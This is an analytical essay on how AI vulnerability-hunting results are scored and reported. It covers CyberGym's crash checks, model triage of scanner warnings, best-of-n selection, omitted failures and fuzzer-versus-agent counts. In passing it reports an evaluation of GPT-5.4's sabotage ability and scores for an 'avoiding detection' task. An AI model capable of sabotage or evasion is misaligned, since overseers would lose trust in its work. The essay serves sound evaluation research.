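When a flaw is already known, a tester can run the agent's input on the program before and after the repair. In CyberGym, an input counts if it crashes the old version but not the new one. Wang and colleagues took this to mean that the input had triggered the intended flaw. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, found that this is usually but not always true.

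They examined one complete run of the benchmark by Claude Code with GLM-5.3, which passed 1,286 of the 1,507 tasks (85.3%). They judged that the input had triggered a different flaw in 89 of the passes, and they had too little evidence to decide in another 10. Without those 99 passes, the score falls to 78.8%.

One of the 89 concerned HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text in fonts. The intended flaw was in the code that reads one type of font table. The agent's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the library. The input passed because the newer version also fixed that second flaw. The agent had found a real bug, so its input would be good evidence in a search for bugs, but the agent had not done the benchmark's task.

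The check also rejects some real findings. In 149 tasks, the agent's input scored nothing because it crashed both versions, but Ding and Wu judged that 20 of these inputs had hit the intended flaw. This can happen when a repair is incomplete. A patch to rawspeed, a library for reading camera files, added a missing check to one branch of the code but not to a similar branch, so an input that hit the right flaw could still crash the "fixed" program. If hitting the intended flaw is all that counts, the agent's score is 80.1%.

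Some of the wrong hits may also come from errors in the benchmark. Ding and Wu found 110 tasks in which both the description and the patch pointed to a different flaw from the one that caused the original crash. These tasks account for 28 of the 89 wrong hits, and an agent that followed the description exactly could have produced them. Ding and Wu's own verdicts also need checking. Matching crash reports settled 782 cases, but an AI model decided most of the rest, and nobody has independently validated its decisions.

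An agent with less guidance could produce a higher proportion of wrong hits. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that frontier models crash CyberGym's programs at least 95% of the time if any flaw counts. Epoch AI also thinks the benchmark's prompt does not make clear enough that only the described flaw counts.

A crash on the old version alone can mislead the agent during its work by strengthening a wrong theory about the flaw. *CyberBinGym*, a 2026 benchmark built on software patches, uses a similar before-and-after test, but even that checks how the program exits rather than which flaw caused it. *CyberBinGym* describes one task on the networking program Open vSwitch in which the model Kimi concentrated on a path that ended in a failed internal check, while the coding agent Codex found the intended memory error and exploited it.

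Rejected inputs can still reveal real flaws. Wang and colleagues examined crashes that persisted in patched or current versions and found 10 previously unknown vulnerabilities and 17 incomplete repairs. However, comparing patched and unpatched versions cannot confirm unknown flaws, because no patched version exists yet.

Many published success checks omit a comparison with a repaired program or harmless input. Chen audited a benchmark of 102 AI-assisted reproductions of known flaws. Most of the reproductions included a script that reported success or failure. In 20 of the 30 cases that Chen could test against a repaired program, the success signal still appeared. It also appeared in 7 of the 19 cases tested with harmless input.

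Overall, the benchmark's own checks accepted 60% of real successes and 55% of failures, so a failure was almost as likely to pass as a success. If a check with these rates screened the 18 reports from 50 runs of Heelan's test, it would pass about 2.4 true reports and 7.7 false ones, raising the share of true reports from 22% to 24%. Chen calls the results exploratory, and nearly all of them come from one benchmark.

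The same audit contains a false negative. In a test of Log4Shell, a famous flaw in a Java logging library, the attack ran the attacker's code, but the check recorded a failure because it was looking for a file that the attack never created. An evaluator who relied on that check would have underestimated the system, and more runs would not have corrected the error.

### Review by a second model or by people

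A second model can review flaws that no crash detector or replay script covers. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) measured how well this works on warnings from static analysis tools, which scan code without running it. The main test set contains 2,740 small Java programs, about half of them vulnerable. At least one of four scanners raised a false alarm on 98.3% of the harmless programs. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 then reviewed the warnings and reduced that share to 6.3%.

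The same agent wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 real flaws, or 22%. The errors were concentrated in a few classes:

| Class of flaw | Real flaws wrongly dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Insecure cookie setting | 50.0% |
| Weak cryptography | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing | 84.5% |

The reviewer can trace an injection flaw from the attacker's input through the code to a dangerous operation. For weak cryptography, the reviewer must judge which methods are still safe and whether the weakness matters in context. The agent often dismissed warnings about weak cryptography as mere advice on good practice.

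If this reviewer screened the reports from 50 runs of Heelan's test at its average error rates, about three of the four true reports and one of the 14 false ones would survive, which would be a great improvement. But the error rates in the table vary around that average, and a reviewer that dismisses a flaw once may dismiss it every time, making further runs useless. A false report by an AI may also be harder to reject than a scanner's warning, because it comes with an argument.

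Model reviewers can also judge a different flaw from the one they were asked about. When agents were asked whether a warning about cryptography was right, they sometimes noticed that the program revealed error details to its users and called the warning correct. The HarfBuzz input passed CyberGym's test because of a similar confusion between two flaws.

Results on real software were more mixed. On 50 warnings from real Java projects, an agent running GPT-5 identified 93% of the false alarms, but 30% of the warnings it dismissed were real flaws. On 50 warnings from recent C and C++ code, the agent running Claude Sonnet 4 did much better, identifying 21 of 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissing one of 28 real flaws. When the same model received all the relevant files at once and had to answer without exploring the code, it identified only 8 of the 22 false alarms. Both models date from 2025,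 so current ones may well do better.

Human triage relies most on judgement, but people can weigh what the software is for, who uses it and what its developers promise in the documentation. They still disagree on some cases. Two experienced programmers labelled the 50 C and C++ warnings for Xiong and Zhang, gave the same answer on 43 and settled the other seven by discussion.

People are also slow at checking findings. Labelling the Java warnings took about 20 hours, or roughly 25 minutes per warning. At that speed, the 18 reports from 50 runs of Heelan's test would take 7.5 hours to review, and the 360 reports from 1,000 runs would take 150 hours.

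Large bug hunts quickly produce more candidates than reviewers can check. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities by May 22, 2026. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8% of those, leaving 21,119 without outside review. By November, the reviewers had more than tripled the number of candidates they had checked, but the backlog across all of Anthropic's models had grown to about 31,600.

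### Echo's comparison of three models

Echo, a company that sells security-hardened software, used several of these checks in a study published in November 2026. It has a commercial interest in the result because it offers a service that uses several models to look for flaws and validates what they find. IT Business Net published the company's announcement as *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026).

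Echo gave Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 the same three open-source projects and the same scaffold. Together the models raised 446 findings. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo then removed duplicates, documented behaviour, false positives and problems an attacker could not reach, which left 121 distinct findings. The 73% drop is not a false-positive rate, because a duplicate of a real flaw is not a false positive.

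The models rated 55 of the 121 findings as high or critical severity, and Echo tried to exploit each of these. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that 31 were confirmed as severe, 11 worked but did less damage than the model had predicted, and 13 did not work. Echo announced that 26% of findings (31 of 121) were confirmed as severe. Echo researcher Yuval Saggie told Smith that 56% (31 of 55) is the fairer figure. It is, because the models did not rate the other 66 as severe.

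GLM-5.3 wrote the exploits that tested all three models' findings. A failed exploit can mean that the finding is false or that GLM-5.3 was not good enough to exploit a real flaw, so some of the 13 findings that failed the test may be real. Echo found GLM-5.3 the least reliable of the three at judging what an attacker could exploit, although the announcement cites Anthropic research that puts GLM-5.3 close to Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits.

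Agreement between models was a poor check on whether a finding was real. All three models flagged eight of the original findings, but only one of those passed the filter. Models can share a mistake, or all report behaviour that the documentation already describes.

Echo's main conclusion is that different models find different flaws. Of the 121 findings, 100 came from one model, 20 from two and one from all three. But each model ran only once per project, and two runs of the same model can also differ. If Echo had instead run three copies of a single model, each with an independent 16% chance of reporting any given flaw, then of 121 flaws found, about 101 would come from one copy, 19 from two and one from all three. The models may well have different strengths, but the overlap figures would be about the same if they did not. Running each model several times would have helped to show whether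 the differences came from the models or from chance.

The three hunts cost about $355 in total: $303 for Mythos, $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3. That is around $11 for each of the 31 confirmed severe findings, excluding validation.

### When a low hit rate does no harm

A defender of repeated attempts can reply that false reports don't matter if a machine discards them. With a near-perfect check, an agent that succeeds once in 1,000 runs still finds a real flaw, and nobody has to read the other 999 outputs. The low hit rate then wastes only computing time. XBOW worked this way, attacking each of many web applications 100 times for each of several types of flaw. At the time of the talk, it had reported 174 vulnerabilities, with about 650 more issues waiting. Finding the maintainers and sending them reports had become the hardest part to automate.

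The reply holds best for memory errors, as long as the agent controls only what an attacker could control. Wang and colleagues cite reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla in which memory errors made up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. The reply also holds well for flaws that let an attacker read files, run commands on a server or reach its internal network, if the tester can plant a secret there first. On systems the tester does not control, replay still works for cross-site scripting and SQL injection, though Dolan-Gavitt expects somewhat more false positives for SQL injection.

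Automatic checking fails for flaws that depend on what the software is supposed to allow. A program can't easily tell whether one user should be able to see another's invoice, or whether a shop meant to let customers combine two discounts. A person can sometimes turn such a question into an automatic check. XBOW's staff planted secrets by hand in Redmine, a project management program, where ordinary users should not see them, and an agent found a way around the access rules. But someone first had to decide which information was private. Even this approach is difficult for weak cryptography and insecure settings, because there may be no secret to steal during the test.

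Better models may be able to prove that more classes of flaw are real by building working exploits for them. Epoch AI partly attributes Mythos Preview's low rate of false positives to this skill, though four of the model's five reports on curl, a heavily audited program, were false positives.

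## What happens to a figure when only the best run or configuration is reported?

Even when every success is real, a published score can be too high because someone picked it from several scores. Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times on each of 40 tasks. One run at every task is a sweep, so the tester has ten sweeps and 400 results. The average over all 400 is pass@1. But a tester who wants to show the agent at its best has other options:

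- **Pass@10** counts a task as solved if any of its ten runs solved it, so it can combine successes from different sweeps.
- **The best whole run** is the sweep with the highest total, including its failures.
- **The best configuration** is the highest-scoring scaffold, if the tester tried more than one.

All of these could be called "best of ten", but they can give very different numbers. If the agent solves each task half the time, its pass@1 is 50%, its best sweep will score about 62%, and its pass@10 is 99.9%.

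### Why the best sweep scores too high

Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of solving each of 40 tasks. In a sweep of all 40 tasks, it solves 20 on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 3.2 tasks. That is 7.9 percentage points, so most sweeps score between 42% and 58%.

A single sweep has about an 8% chance of solving at least 25 tasks, a score of 62.5%. With ten sweeps, the chance that at least one does so is 55%. The expected score of the best sweep is roughly the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is 0.56 for two sweeps, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. For this agent, that gives expected best scores of 54%, 59%, 62% and 70%, so the first few extra sweeps add the most per sweep.

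Reporting only the best run inflates the score more on small benchmarks. The best of ten sweeps would average 74% on a benchmark of ten tasks, but 52% on one with 1,507 tasks, the size of CyberGym.

The inflation also depends on how consistent the agent is. Each agent in the next table has a true average of 50% on 40 tasks.

| How often the agent solves each task | Standard deviation of one sweep | Expected best of ten sweeps | Pass@10 |
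|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tasks half the time | 7.9 points | 62% | 99.9% |
| 20 tasks 90% of the time, 20 tasks 10% of the time | 4.7 points | 57% | 83% |
| 20 tasks always, 20 tasks never | 0 | 50% | 50% |

If the agent always solves the same 20 tasks, every sweep gives the same score, so reporting only the best one does not raise the figure. Real agents can come close to this. T-Agent succeeded on only four of CVE-Bench's 40 flaws, so no sweep could have scored above 10%, and its average was 8%.

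Selection can also reverse a ranking. Suppose agent A solves each task 50% of the time and agent B 55% of the time. With one sweep each, A would score higher than B 29% of the time. If A's developer runs ten sweeps and reports the best, while B gets only one, A would score higher 74% of the time.

Giving both agents ten sweeps helps, but comparing their best sweeps can still favor the worse agent. Suppose agent C solves the same 22 of 40 tasks in every sweep, so it always scores 55%. Agent A is worse on average, but its best of ten sweeps would beat C's score 91% of the time. Comparing the averages of all ten sweeps would put C ahead about 98% of the time.

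### The $50 run

A reported cost can also come from the best run. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The most serious flaw it found was in how OpenBSD handles selective acknowledgement (SACK), a feature that lets a computer report which pieces of a transmission have arrived. An attacker could use the flaw to crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic.

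The find is real. The OpenBSD developer Bluhm (2026) lists it in *From Report to Patch, the OpenBSD Errata Process* as a good report of a remote kernel crash, though Bluhm puts the bug's age at 24 years and Anthropic puts it at 27.

The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues add that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody can know in advance which run will succeed. Anthropic had to pay for all thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total. That is an average of less than $20 per run, so the successful run may have cost more than average.

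The $20,000 also paid for several dozen other findings, so it is not quite the price of the SACK flaw alone. If "several dozen" means between 36 and 60, each finding cost at most about $330 to $560 on average. But the findings differed greatly in severity, and the SACK flaw was the only one that serious.

The thousand runs were also spread across the code rather than repeating one task. Anthropic asks each agent to focus on a different file, starting with the files most likely to contain bugs, so probably few runs looked at the SACK code at all. Someone who already knew which file to search might well repeat the discovery for about $50, but knowing where to look is a large part of finding a flaw.

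Some coverage repeated the under-$50 figure without the explanation. *Mythos × OpenBSD SACK Zero-Day • Enhanced Demo* (2026), an online explainer, has "Cost under $50 per successful run" in its headline summary, which makes the cost of one run look like the usual cost of finding a vulnerability. *TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, on a security company's website, gives the $20,000 total but adds that "a single-file vulnerability survey runs under $50". That is a fair price for running the model on one file, but not for finding a vulnerability, because a thousand runs produced only several dozen findings and most runs therefore added none.

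For the video library FFmpeg, Carlini and colleagues report only the total cost, roughly $10,000 for several hundred runs, which found several important flaws. Because they don't give a cost for each run, nobody can quote the low cost of a single successful one.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers the testing of GPT-5.2, uses Irregular's cost per success, a measure that includes the cost of failed runs. This cost averaged $10.80 on challenges in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But the average covers only the challenges that the model solved, so it leaves out the money spent on the others.

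### OpenAI's "best set of rollouts"

Another score in the GPT-5.2 card is harder to interpret. OpenAI tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver must retrieve a hidden string. It ran 16 rollouts (runs) on each challenge, "recording the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts". OpenAI does not define "best set", which could mean at least three things.

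OpenAI may have used the ordinary estimate of pass@12, which averages over every way of choosing 12 of the 16 runs, in which case "best set" is loose wording. Or it may have chosen the 12 most successful runs for each challenge. A single success among the 16 runs would then count the challenge as solved, so the score would be pass@16. The next table shows what each method would give for a single challenge.

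| Successes in 16 runs | Average over all sets of 12 | Best 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 75% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 100% |

The third possibility is that a "set" is a complete batch of 16 runs per challenge, and that OpenAI ran several batches with different prompts or scaffolds and reported the highest-scoring one. The reported figure would then be a best-configuration score. This is plausible because the card says OpenAI tried a variety of prompts and scaffolds where relevant.

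The choice between the two methods in the table has a limited effect on the score for a whole benchmark. Taking the best 12 runs would raise the expected score by at most 10.5 percentage points, and by that much only if the model solved each challenge in about 7% of its runs. If OpenAI chose among batches, the gain would have no such limit, because it would depend on how many batches there were and how much they differed.

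For most readers, the number of runs, 12, is more important than the choice of the "best set". A model that solves a challenge in only 7% of its runs has a 58% chance of solving it at least once in 12 runs (its pass@12), whichever batch the runs came from.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) repeats the sentence about 16 rollouts and the best set. OpenAI's April card for GPT-5.5 still lists the professional capture-the-flag challenges among its tests. In June, Epoch AI quoted the same wording to describe the method behind OpenAI's scores, which it used in an index of about fifteen benchmarks. The index also includes results based on one, eight and 16 attempts. These differences do less harm because models on the same benchmark mostly get the same number of attempts, but they make the index a poor guide to how often a model succeeds.

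In OpenAI's tests on simulated networks, a model passes a scenario if at least one of its 16 runs succeeds. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11, which OpenAI calls "a step down". The two models differ on one scenario, in which the agent has to get past a firewall. If both had a 5% chance of success per run on that scenario, each would pass it 56% of the time, and about half the time one would pass and the other would fail. Chance may also explain why the older GPT-5.2-Codex passed a scenario called Leaked Token that both newer models failed.

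### The best scaffold

Unlike a lucky sweep, a good scaffold is something a user can choose, so a best-configuration score can be a fair guide to what a model does when a skilled person uses it.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* discloses that its FrontierCyber results are "best-harness success rates", meaning the rates achieved by the strongest-performing scaffold. In these tests, models attack current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of the 197 challenges.

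Some of the winning scaffold's lead may still be luck. Suppose a tester tries five equally good scaffolds on the 40 coin-toss tasks, with one sweep each. The best will score about 59% on average, although all five have a true rate of 50%. If the tester then runs the winner again and reports only the new result, the expected score falls back to 50%. A scaffold that really is better keeps its lead. (A rerun on the same tasks will not expose a scaffold that its developers have tuned to those tasks.)

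The score also depends on whether the tester picks one scaffold for the whole benchmark or a different one for each task. If two scaffolds each solve half the tasks, with no overlap, each scores 50%, but picking the better result on each task gives 100%. A user can match the 100% only by running both scaffolds and having a way to recognise the right answer. Irregular groups its rates into four difficulty bands but does not say whether it chose the best scaffold once overall, for each band or for each challenge.

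For one benchmark in its index, Lee and Brumley's ExploitBench, Epoch AI took the better of two settings for each model on each task. Each task uses a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Epoch AI says this changed the results only slightly. For the April version of Claude Mythos Preview, it used averages from the benchmark's website. Taking the better setting could therefore only have helped the other models, so it cannot explain why Mythos Preview came out ahead.

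Irregular also runs CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, and reports both the average success rate and the number of scenarios each model solved at least once. The results for GPT-5.4 appear in OpenAI's March card, and those for the other two models appear in Irregular's own reports.

| Model | Average success rate | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11% | 5 of 11 (45%) |
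| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28% | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 9 of 10 (90%) |

Counting a scenario as solved if any run succeeds inflates the weakest model's score most. For GPT-5.4, the resulting figure is about four times the average success rate, but for GPT-6 Astra it is only one and a half times. This method also understates progress. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra, the share of scenarios solved at least once doubled, while the average success rate rose more than fivefold.

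On Irregular's 22 shorter challenges, the two measures rank the models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 22 at least once, and GPT-6 Astra solved 20. But in Irregular's later comparison, Astra had the higher average in all three categories: 100% against 94% on network attacks, 100% against 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and 52% against 51% on avoiding detection. Irregular does not say how many runs each challenge got, so Sol may have solved more challenges because it had more runs.

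Changes to a benchmark can also distort comparisons. Irregular compared two models on the same version of FrontierCyber, where GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, so Astra solved about two and a half times as many. Comparing Astra's rate with Sol's 19 of 197 in the earlier report would suggest a fourfold improvement. The later report does not state whether its rates are also best-harness rates. If they are, the comparison is fair only if the search for the best harness was similar for both models.

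### When the maximum is the right figure

An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has good reason to look for its best result, because attackers will keep the scaffold that works and discard the rest. OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, because better prompts, longer runs or further training might reveal more capability.

This defence works for existence claims, which need only one success. But the best sweep is not a lower bound on the success rate, since in the coin-toss example it is 62% when the true rate is 50%. It also understates the ceiling, because the agent can solve nearly all of the tasks if it gets ten tries at each. Reports should give pass@10 for the ceiling and the average for the rate.

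The best result is most informative when it is low. OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.5 had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability by giving the model large amounts of computing power and several stages of checking, and setting it to work on widely used, well-defended software. The model produced no working exploit of critical severity against any of the projects in their standard configurations. This failure is much better evidence of a limit than a low average from runs with little computing power would be.

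The same logic applies to a biology test in which OpenAI had two models predict how mutations affect a protein. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40, and a version trained not to refuse requests scored 0.35. OpenAI reported both scores and said that its table gives the maximum. A score of 0.60 would have raised concern, so using the higher score made the test more cautious, and the result was still reassuring.

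The defence does not apply to claims about how often a model succeeds, what a typical success costs, or which of two models is better when one had more tries. OpenAI itself reports pass@1 instead for CVE-Bench, reasoning that consistency affects both an attacker's costs and the chance of evading systems that look for many attempts.

Publishing the average next to the maximum lets readers use whichever fits their question, as long as every figure has a label. In OpenAI's March card, the testing organisation Apollo Research gives GPT-5.4 a mean score of 0.56 and a best-of-10 score of 0.74 on a test of sabotage ability. It then compares the model with GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88, without saying which kind of score that is. GPT-5.3-Codex's lead is 0.32 if its score is a mean, or 0.14 if it is a best-of-10.

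## What is lost when failures are left out of the count?

Sean Heelan could report that o3 found the flaw in 8% of runs only because he also counted the 92 runs that missed it. If he had published only the eight correct reports, readers would have learned that o3 can find such a flaw, but not whether it had needed eight runs or 8,000.

The denominator of a success rate should include everything the tester tried. Testers can leave out attempts at four levels: runs that failed, targets where the agent found nothing, configurations they tried and dropped, and reports that reviewers rejected. Published results can be complete at one level and incomplete at another. For example, a company may publish every run on one library but omit 19 other libraries where its agent found nothing.

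### Barren targets, dropped configurations and rejected reports

In one part of the *SWE-Test* benchmark (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), five AI models each spent 12 hours looking for bugs in each of 11 programs, for a total of 55 searches. The models found 13 different bugs in six of the programs, though not all of the bugs were necessarily security flaws. The results table also includes the five programs where no model found anything, among them OpenSSL and PHP. Overall, 11 of the 55 searches, or 20%, led to a confirmed bug. Leaving out those five programs would have raised the rate to 11 of 30, or 37%. Four of the five models found a bug in the JavaScript engine QuickJS, so a paper about that program alone could have reported a success rate of 80%.

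Companies have little reason to announce that their agent found nothing. One such result became public in August 2026 because Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the data-transfer tool curl, posted that Claude Mythos could find no more flaws in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, quotes the post and describes a search of the same code by AISLE, a company with a competing system. The search produced 29 reports, and AISLE counts six CVEs among its discoveries.

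The empty lists did not mean that curl was free of flaws. But the "zero" in AISLE's headline needs context, because an earlier Mythos scan had already led to one confirmed vulnerability in curl. The comparison also covers only one project, and AISLE, which came out ahead, chose to publicise it.

Dropped configurations can matter just as much. In the main part of SWE-Test, the agent has to construct an input that sends a program down a chosen path. When the agent could check how close it was, the model Kimi-K2.6 passed 35.0% of the tasks with the Claude Code scaffold, 16.7% with its own developer's scaffold and 3.7% with Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. A tester who tried all three and published only the 35.0% would hide how much the result depended on the scaffold.

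Reporting the configurations that performed worse also helps other researchers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find logic bugs, in which software breaks its own implicit rules, often without crashing. The simplest methods worked best, so readers can avoid building the elaborate ones.

Rejected reports can outnumber accepted ones. In November 2026, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects at their maintainers' request, sent curl 45 vulnerability reports. Anthropic's analysis had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026). The maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its proposed change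 would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

Of these 45 reports, 11% correctly identified a vulnerability and 91% (41) identified a real problem, so the scanner's success rate depends heavily on which is counted. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities, and adds that curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability.

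The 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard is closer in meaning to the 91%. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if an outside security firm judges the bug to be real. That includes bugs that someone had already reported and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because the bugs fall outside what the project tries to defend against. The 11% does not show that the 94.2% is wrong, because no outside firm had screened the scanner's reports to curl.

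Reviewers can also accept a finding but reject its severity rating. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Outsiders can check the curl figures and count the rejections because the project now handles minor reports in public. Stenberg (2026) announced the change in October, in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, as a way to cope with an "avalanche" of reports.

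### The file drawer and the garden of forking paths

Leaving out targets where an AI found no vulnerabilities is a form of what the psychologist Robert Rosenthal called the file drawer problem in 1979. Journals publish the studies that find an effect, while the rest stay in researchers' file drawers. The published record then shows more and larger effects than the research as a whole.

Suppose a company runs an agent ten times on each of 20 libraries, and each run has a 5% chance of finding a flaw. The agent will succeed in about 10 of the 200 runs and find nothing at all in about 12 of the libraries. If the company reports only on the other eight, readers will see about 10 successes in 80 runs, or 12.5%. That is two and a half times the true rate, even if the company reports every failed run on those eight libraries.

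The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken described a different problem, which they called the garden of forking paths. An analyst who has seen the data has many choices to make, such as which runs to exclude and what counts as a success. The analyst can make each choice only once, in good faith, without comparing alternatives, and still get a biased result if different data would have led to different choices.

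The invented company's agent succeeded in 3 of 100 runs on an image library. Suppose the company's engineers read the log and find that the library failed to compile in 20 of the failed runs and the agent ran out of tokens in another 30. They exclude both groups, since a run without a working library isn't a fair test and a run that hit its limit never finished. That leaves 3 successes in 50 runs, which doubles the success rate from 3% to 6%.

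Excluding the compile failures is reasonable if setting up the library was not part of the agent's job. The engineers could have excluded those runs without knowing how they ended, and counting them as the agent's failures would understate its skill. Excluding the runs that hit the token limit is harder to justify. The engineers would very likely have kept such a run if it had saved a working crash file before it stopped, so their rule removes only failures. Preregistration, in which researchers publish their rules before they collect the data, guards against exclusions that depend on the result.

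Real exclusions are often hard to notice. SWE-Test runs each configuration once on each of 60 tasks and excludes trials that returned no score from the pass rates. Shi and colleagues report one success and a pass rate of 3.7% for Kimi-K2.6 in Terminus 2. One success is 3.7% of 27 trials, which would mean that more than half of the 60 were excluded. Over all 60, the rate would be 1.7%.

The loss may have been much smaller, though. The researchers have logs of 54 trials for this configuration, and two successes in 54 would also be 3.7%, so the single success could be a mistake. Printing the number of valid trials beside the rate would settle the question. Shi and colleagues do warn readers to be cautious when comparing rates with different denominators, and all seven models they compare in Claude Code have the full 60 trials.

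Dropping unscored trials doesn't bias the pass rate if they are a random sample of all the trials. If hard tasks are more likely to break the test equipment, the remaining tasks are easier and the pass rate comes out too high. If the equipment sometimes loses a correct answer, counting unscored trials as failures makes the rate over all 60 trials too low. A tester who doesn't know why the scores are missing can publish both the rate over scored trials and the rate over all 60.

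### Fuzzilli against Big Sleep

Google runs two automated systems that look for bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs, and Big Sleep is an AI agent. Groß (2026) compared them in *Fuzzers vs. AI* for Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers.

The comparison is fairly direct, because both systems search newly added code. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines and usually starts testing a change within a few hours. Big Sleep runs once a day, reviews the latest changes and writes a test case for any bug it finds. Both send their results to ClusterFuzz, which sorts the crashes and files bug reports. Groß counted the reports from April 2026, when Big Sleep's automatic searches began, to September 2026.

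| What counts | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bug reports | 316 | 441 | Big Sleep, by 40% |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 178 | 95 | Fuzzilli, by 87% |
| Vulnerabilities that led to a fix | 37 | 45 | Big Sleep, by 22% |

The leader changes with each filter, and there is a decent argument for each of the three. Counting all reports makes sense for a team that wants to fix every kind of bug. But Big Sleep's early reports included many faults in how V8 was configured and put together. In one case, a mechanism meant to block unsafe settings did not yet work properly. Groß considers such reports legitimate but of little importance for security.

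Keeping only the reports labelled as vulnerabilities removes most of those faults and puts Fuzzilli far ahead, but many of the remaining reports were duplicates or described behaviour that the developers intended. Groß could not keep just the reports marked "fixed", because ClusterFuzz closes some reports automatically. On May 11, for example, it filed a report from Fuzzilli and closed it the same day without any action by a developer. Fuzzilli had probably hit a bug already recorded in ClusterFuzz, but with a slightly different crash. When a developer fixed the bug, Fuzzilli's test case stopped causing a crash too.

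Groß therefore chose to count "actionable" vulnerabilities, meaning reports that nobody has marked as a duplicate or as intended behaviour and that at least one code fix mentions. The fix shows that a developer took the problem seriously enough to change the program. This is the best of the three counts for judging security work, but it may undercount a system's findings, because its report of a flaw that another system reported first can be marked as a duplicate.

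The two systems lose different shares of their reports at each stage. Of Fuzzilli's reports, 56% were labeled vulnerabilities, but only 21% of those led to a fix. For Big Sleep, the figures were 22% and 47%. Overall, 12% of Fuzzilli's reports and 10% of Big Sleep's were labeled vulnerabilities and led to a fix.

An AI company could have reported only the first row of the table, with 40% more bugs, and a fuzzer company only the second, in which fuzzing finds nearly twice as many vulnerabilities as AI. Groß also chose the final filter after seeing how the others changed the numbers, which is a forking path. But Groß published all three counts and the database searches behind the first two, so readers can see how much the answer depends on the choice of filter.

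Groß calls the final result "roughly a tie" with a small advantage for Big Sleep, which is fair, because if the systems were equally productive and their finds independent, a gap of eight or more would appear by chance more than 40% of the time.

The comparison between ClusterFuzz and Big Sleep, the AI system, gives no cost per bug. Google's engineers have done some work to make ClusterFuzz efficient but not Big Sleep, and they have not tuned either to find bugs as cheaply as possible. A cost figure might therefore make the AI approach look more expensive than it needs to be. Without one, the counts show what each system contributed over six months, but not which would find more bugs with the same budget.

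The systems also found different bugs, with an overlap of only about 25% in the six months of reports. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate overlap, and separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023 showed an overlap of roughly 60%. By either figure, many of the flaws could be found by only one approach, and Groß recommends using both.

### Counting published vulnerabilities

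Outsiders who cannot see a company's logs often count CVEs instead. For the security company VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, researcher Patrick Garrity combined two lists of flaws found with the help of AI, one of them compiled at Berkeley. Together they contained 1,061 CVEs, and attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%).

The report also covers Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and its partners use Claude Mythos Preview and other models to find flaws in important software. Anthropic announced 23,019 findings in May. By late July, Garrity could trace 126 CVEs to those findings, and attackers had exploited one of them. VulnCheck concludes that AI vulnerability discovery has been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today" and that its impact is "real but modest".

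The 126 CVEs are only about 0.5% of the 23,019 findings, but most of the other findings had no realistic chance of becoming CVEs because the maintainers had not heard of them. Before a finding becomes a CVE, someone has to review it, report it to the maintainers and wait for them to respond, all of which is slow. By May 22, Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of the findings. The 126 CVEs equal 8% of that number. The low share of CVEs among all the findings therefore doesn't show that the rest were worthless.

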